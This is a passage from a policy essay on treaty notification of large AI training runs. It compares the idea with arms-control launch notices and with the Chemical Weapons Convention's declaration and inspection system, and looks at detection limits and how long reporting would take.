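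| Missile launches | 1 | 0% | 26% | 51% |
| Additions to chemical plans | 5 | 0% | 29% | 54% |
| Military exercises | 42 | 10% | 60% | 85% |
| Nuclear tests | 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows are little better than a notice on the day training starts.

### What outsiders can see

A country that gives notice under an arms-control treaty is explaining an event that the recipient would probably see anyway. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once, seismometers pick up large underground explosions, and satellites photograph columns of tanks. A country that launches a missile without notice therefore exposes its own violation.

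Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions, so satellites alone wouldn't reveal an undeclared run. In Gan's example, a one-in-three chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating. Satellites and radar easily provide that chance for missile launches, but for training runs most of it would have to come from inspectors, meters inside the building and informants.

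Chemical plants are a closer comparison, because the same building can produce dye or a weapon ingredient and look the same from outside. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore combines declarations with inspections. DESNZ's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016), written for British companies, explains that inspectors check declarations first hand and that the process should deter violations. But chemicals leave traces that inspectors can sample, while a training run leaves mainly data, which a developer can delete.

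Even with sampling, declarations can be false. Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013, and a decade later the OPCW still couldn't confirm that the declaration was complete.

The Convention also shows how to deal with private companies. A government knows when its own armed forces plan to launch missiles or hold exercises, but it may not know what an AI company intends to train. Under the Convention, companies report to their government, which then reports to the OPCW. A treaty deadline has to allow time for both steps. If a national regulator needed ten days to check and forward a notice, companies would have to file 15 days before a run to give the treaty body five days' warning.
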